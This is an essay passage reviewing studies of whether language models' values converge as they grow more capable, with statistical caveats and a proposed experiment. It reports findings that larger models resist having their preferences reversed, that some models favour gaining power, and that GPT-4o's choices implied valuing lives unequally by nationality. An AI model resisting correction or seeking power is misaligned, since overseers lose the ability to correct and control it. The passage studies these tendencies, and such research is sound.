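Language models are the first machines on which anyone can test the statistical reading directly, because there are many of them, they vary in ability, and they answer questions about their preferences. In the best-known test, *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The pairs came from 500 outcomes the researchers wrote, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't look like a preference, and repeated the questions to get a probability for each choice.

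They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. The method treats the utility of an outcome x as a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so the published formula for the probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time.

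Each model now had a list of 500 utilities, and the researchers compared the lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. They ordered the models by their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Models with higher scores had utilities more similar to each other's, and this held across model families from different developers. The researchers call this pattern "utility convergence".

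Capability also predicted some particular values, but not all. More capable models were more opposed to an AI gaining power by coercion, although a few capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also less willing to have their preferences reversed in the future. How much a model favoured gaining power without coercion didn't depend on its capability. The values that models shared weren't always good. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

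Some of the apparent convergence in values may arise because larger models' values are measured with less noise. A weak model that answers almost at random will look different from every other model, whatever it values. When two measurements are noisy, the correlation between them shrinks to the true correlation multiplied by √(r₁ · r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each measurement that are signal. Identical values would produce a correlation of 0.3 between two weak models with 30% signal and 0.9 between two strong models with 90% signal. Mazeika and colleagues also found that preferences become more consistent as models grow, with the largest models showing circular preferences less than 1% of the time. *Value Portrait* (2025) tested 44 models and found that, within a family, larger models had distinct preferences among values, while smaller ones gave all the values similar scores.

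Later studies comparing models with people found conflicting effects of size. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Across 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the distance from human preferences was proportional to size to the power −0.10. A model ten times as large was thus about 21% closer to human preferences, and one a thousand times as large was about half as far away. Size accounted for half of the variation in distance. The study suggests that larger models may be converging on a more universal moral profile or may simply be more consistent.

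*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite trend with other questions. It gave models 116 short moral stories that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models gave more weight to harm and fairness, relative to authority, loyalty and sanctity, than the Americans did, and each developer's larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. Both results can be right, because larger models could agree with people more about cars and less about loyalty. If so, a model's size is evidence about its values, but not simply evidence that they are closer to human values.

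A third study, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), found no systematic relation between a model's size and its willingness to accept limits on rights. It compared three sizes of model in each of three families, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Mistral 2. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the study notes that one might appear in larger models. Gemma 3's answers also shifted readily at every size when the prompt gave the model a different persona, which makes it doubtful that they reflect a final goal.

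*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten of the most capable models 3,000 everyday dilemmas in which each option expressed some value, and the choices of every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or higher. Chinese models behaved almost identically to the others. But the average choices of 47 people also correlated with those of the models at 0.99, so the test may not be sensitive enough to tell different value systems apart. Averages can also hide disagreement. Two agents could each choose kindness over ambition in 60% of dilemmas and still make the same choice in only 20% of them.

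The same study gives reason for caution about questionnaires. Models' descriptions of their own values correlated at only 0.32 with the values they acted on in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap between verdicts and reasons. Leading models gave the same moral verdict as one another 91.2% of the time on average, and three of them matched the majority of human judges 88% to 89% of the time, but the models and the people gave different moral grounds for their verdicts. Agents that agree about familiar cases for different reasons may disagree about new ones, much as the contractor and the paperclip maximizer behave differently once the payments stop.

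### Shared data and shared aims

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the convergence they found comes from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text. Similarly, if 23 students learn from the same textbook, the best students will give the most similar answers. Their agreement reflects the textbook and doesn't show that intelligent people who learned from other textbooks would agree with them.

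Developers' aims have the same effect. Most companies want an assistant that is helpful and inoffensive, and they may put more effort into training their largest models to be that way. A large model could then have more typical values because of the extra training. Different aims can also create a false link. If one company made only small models and trained them to prize loyalty, while another made only large models and trained them to prize fairness, size would predict values perfectly across the two companies but not at all within either. Comparing models from a single developer, as the studies of moral foundations and human rights did, removes this problem. But a developer's larger models may still differ from its smaller ones in their data and later training.

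The 23 models are also closer to a few independent observations than to 23, because they come from a handful of companies and learned from much the same text. Training can also change the values being measured. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated assembly of American citizens, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

A better test would vary the values in the training data independently of model size. Researchers could train small, medium and large models on each of two large text collections that contain the same facts but express different values. If greater intelligence makes goals converge, the large models from the two collections should have more similar values than the small ones, after a correction for noise. If the training data determine the goals, larger models should match the values of their own collection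 more closely, and the difference between the two groups should grow with size. None of the studies above did this. Until someone does, the correlations they found can help predict the values of the next model from the same companies, but they provide very little evidence about a model whose makers want something else.
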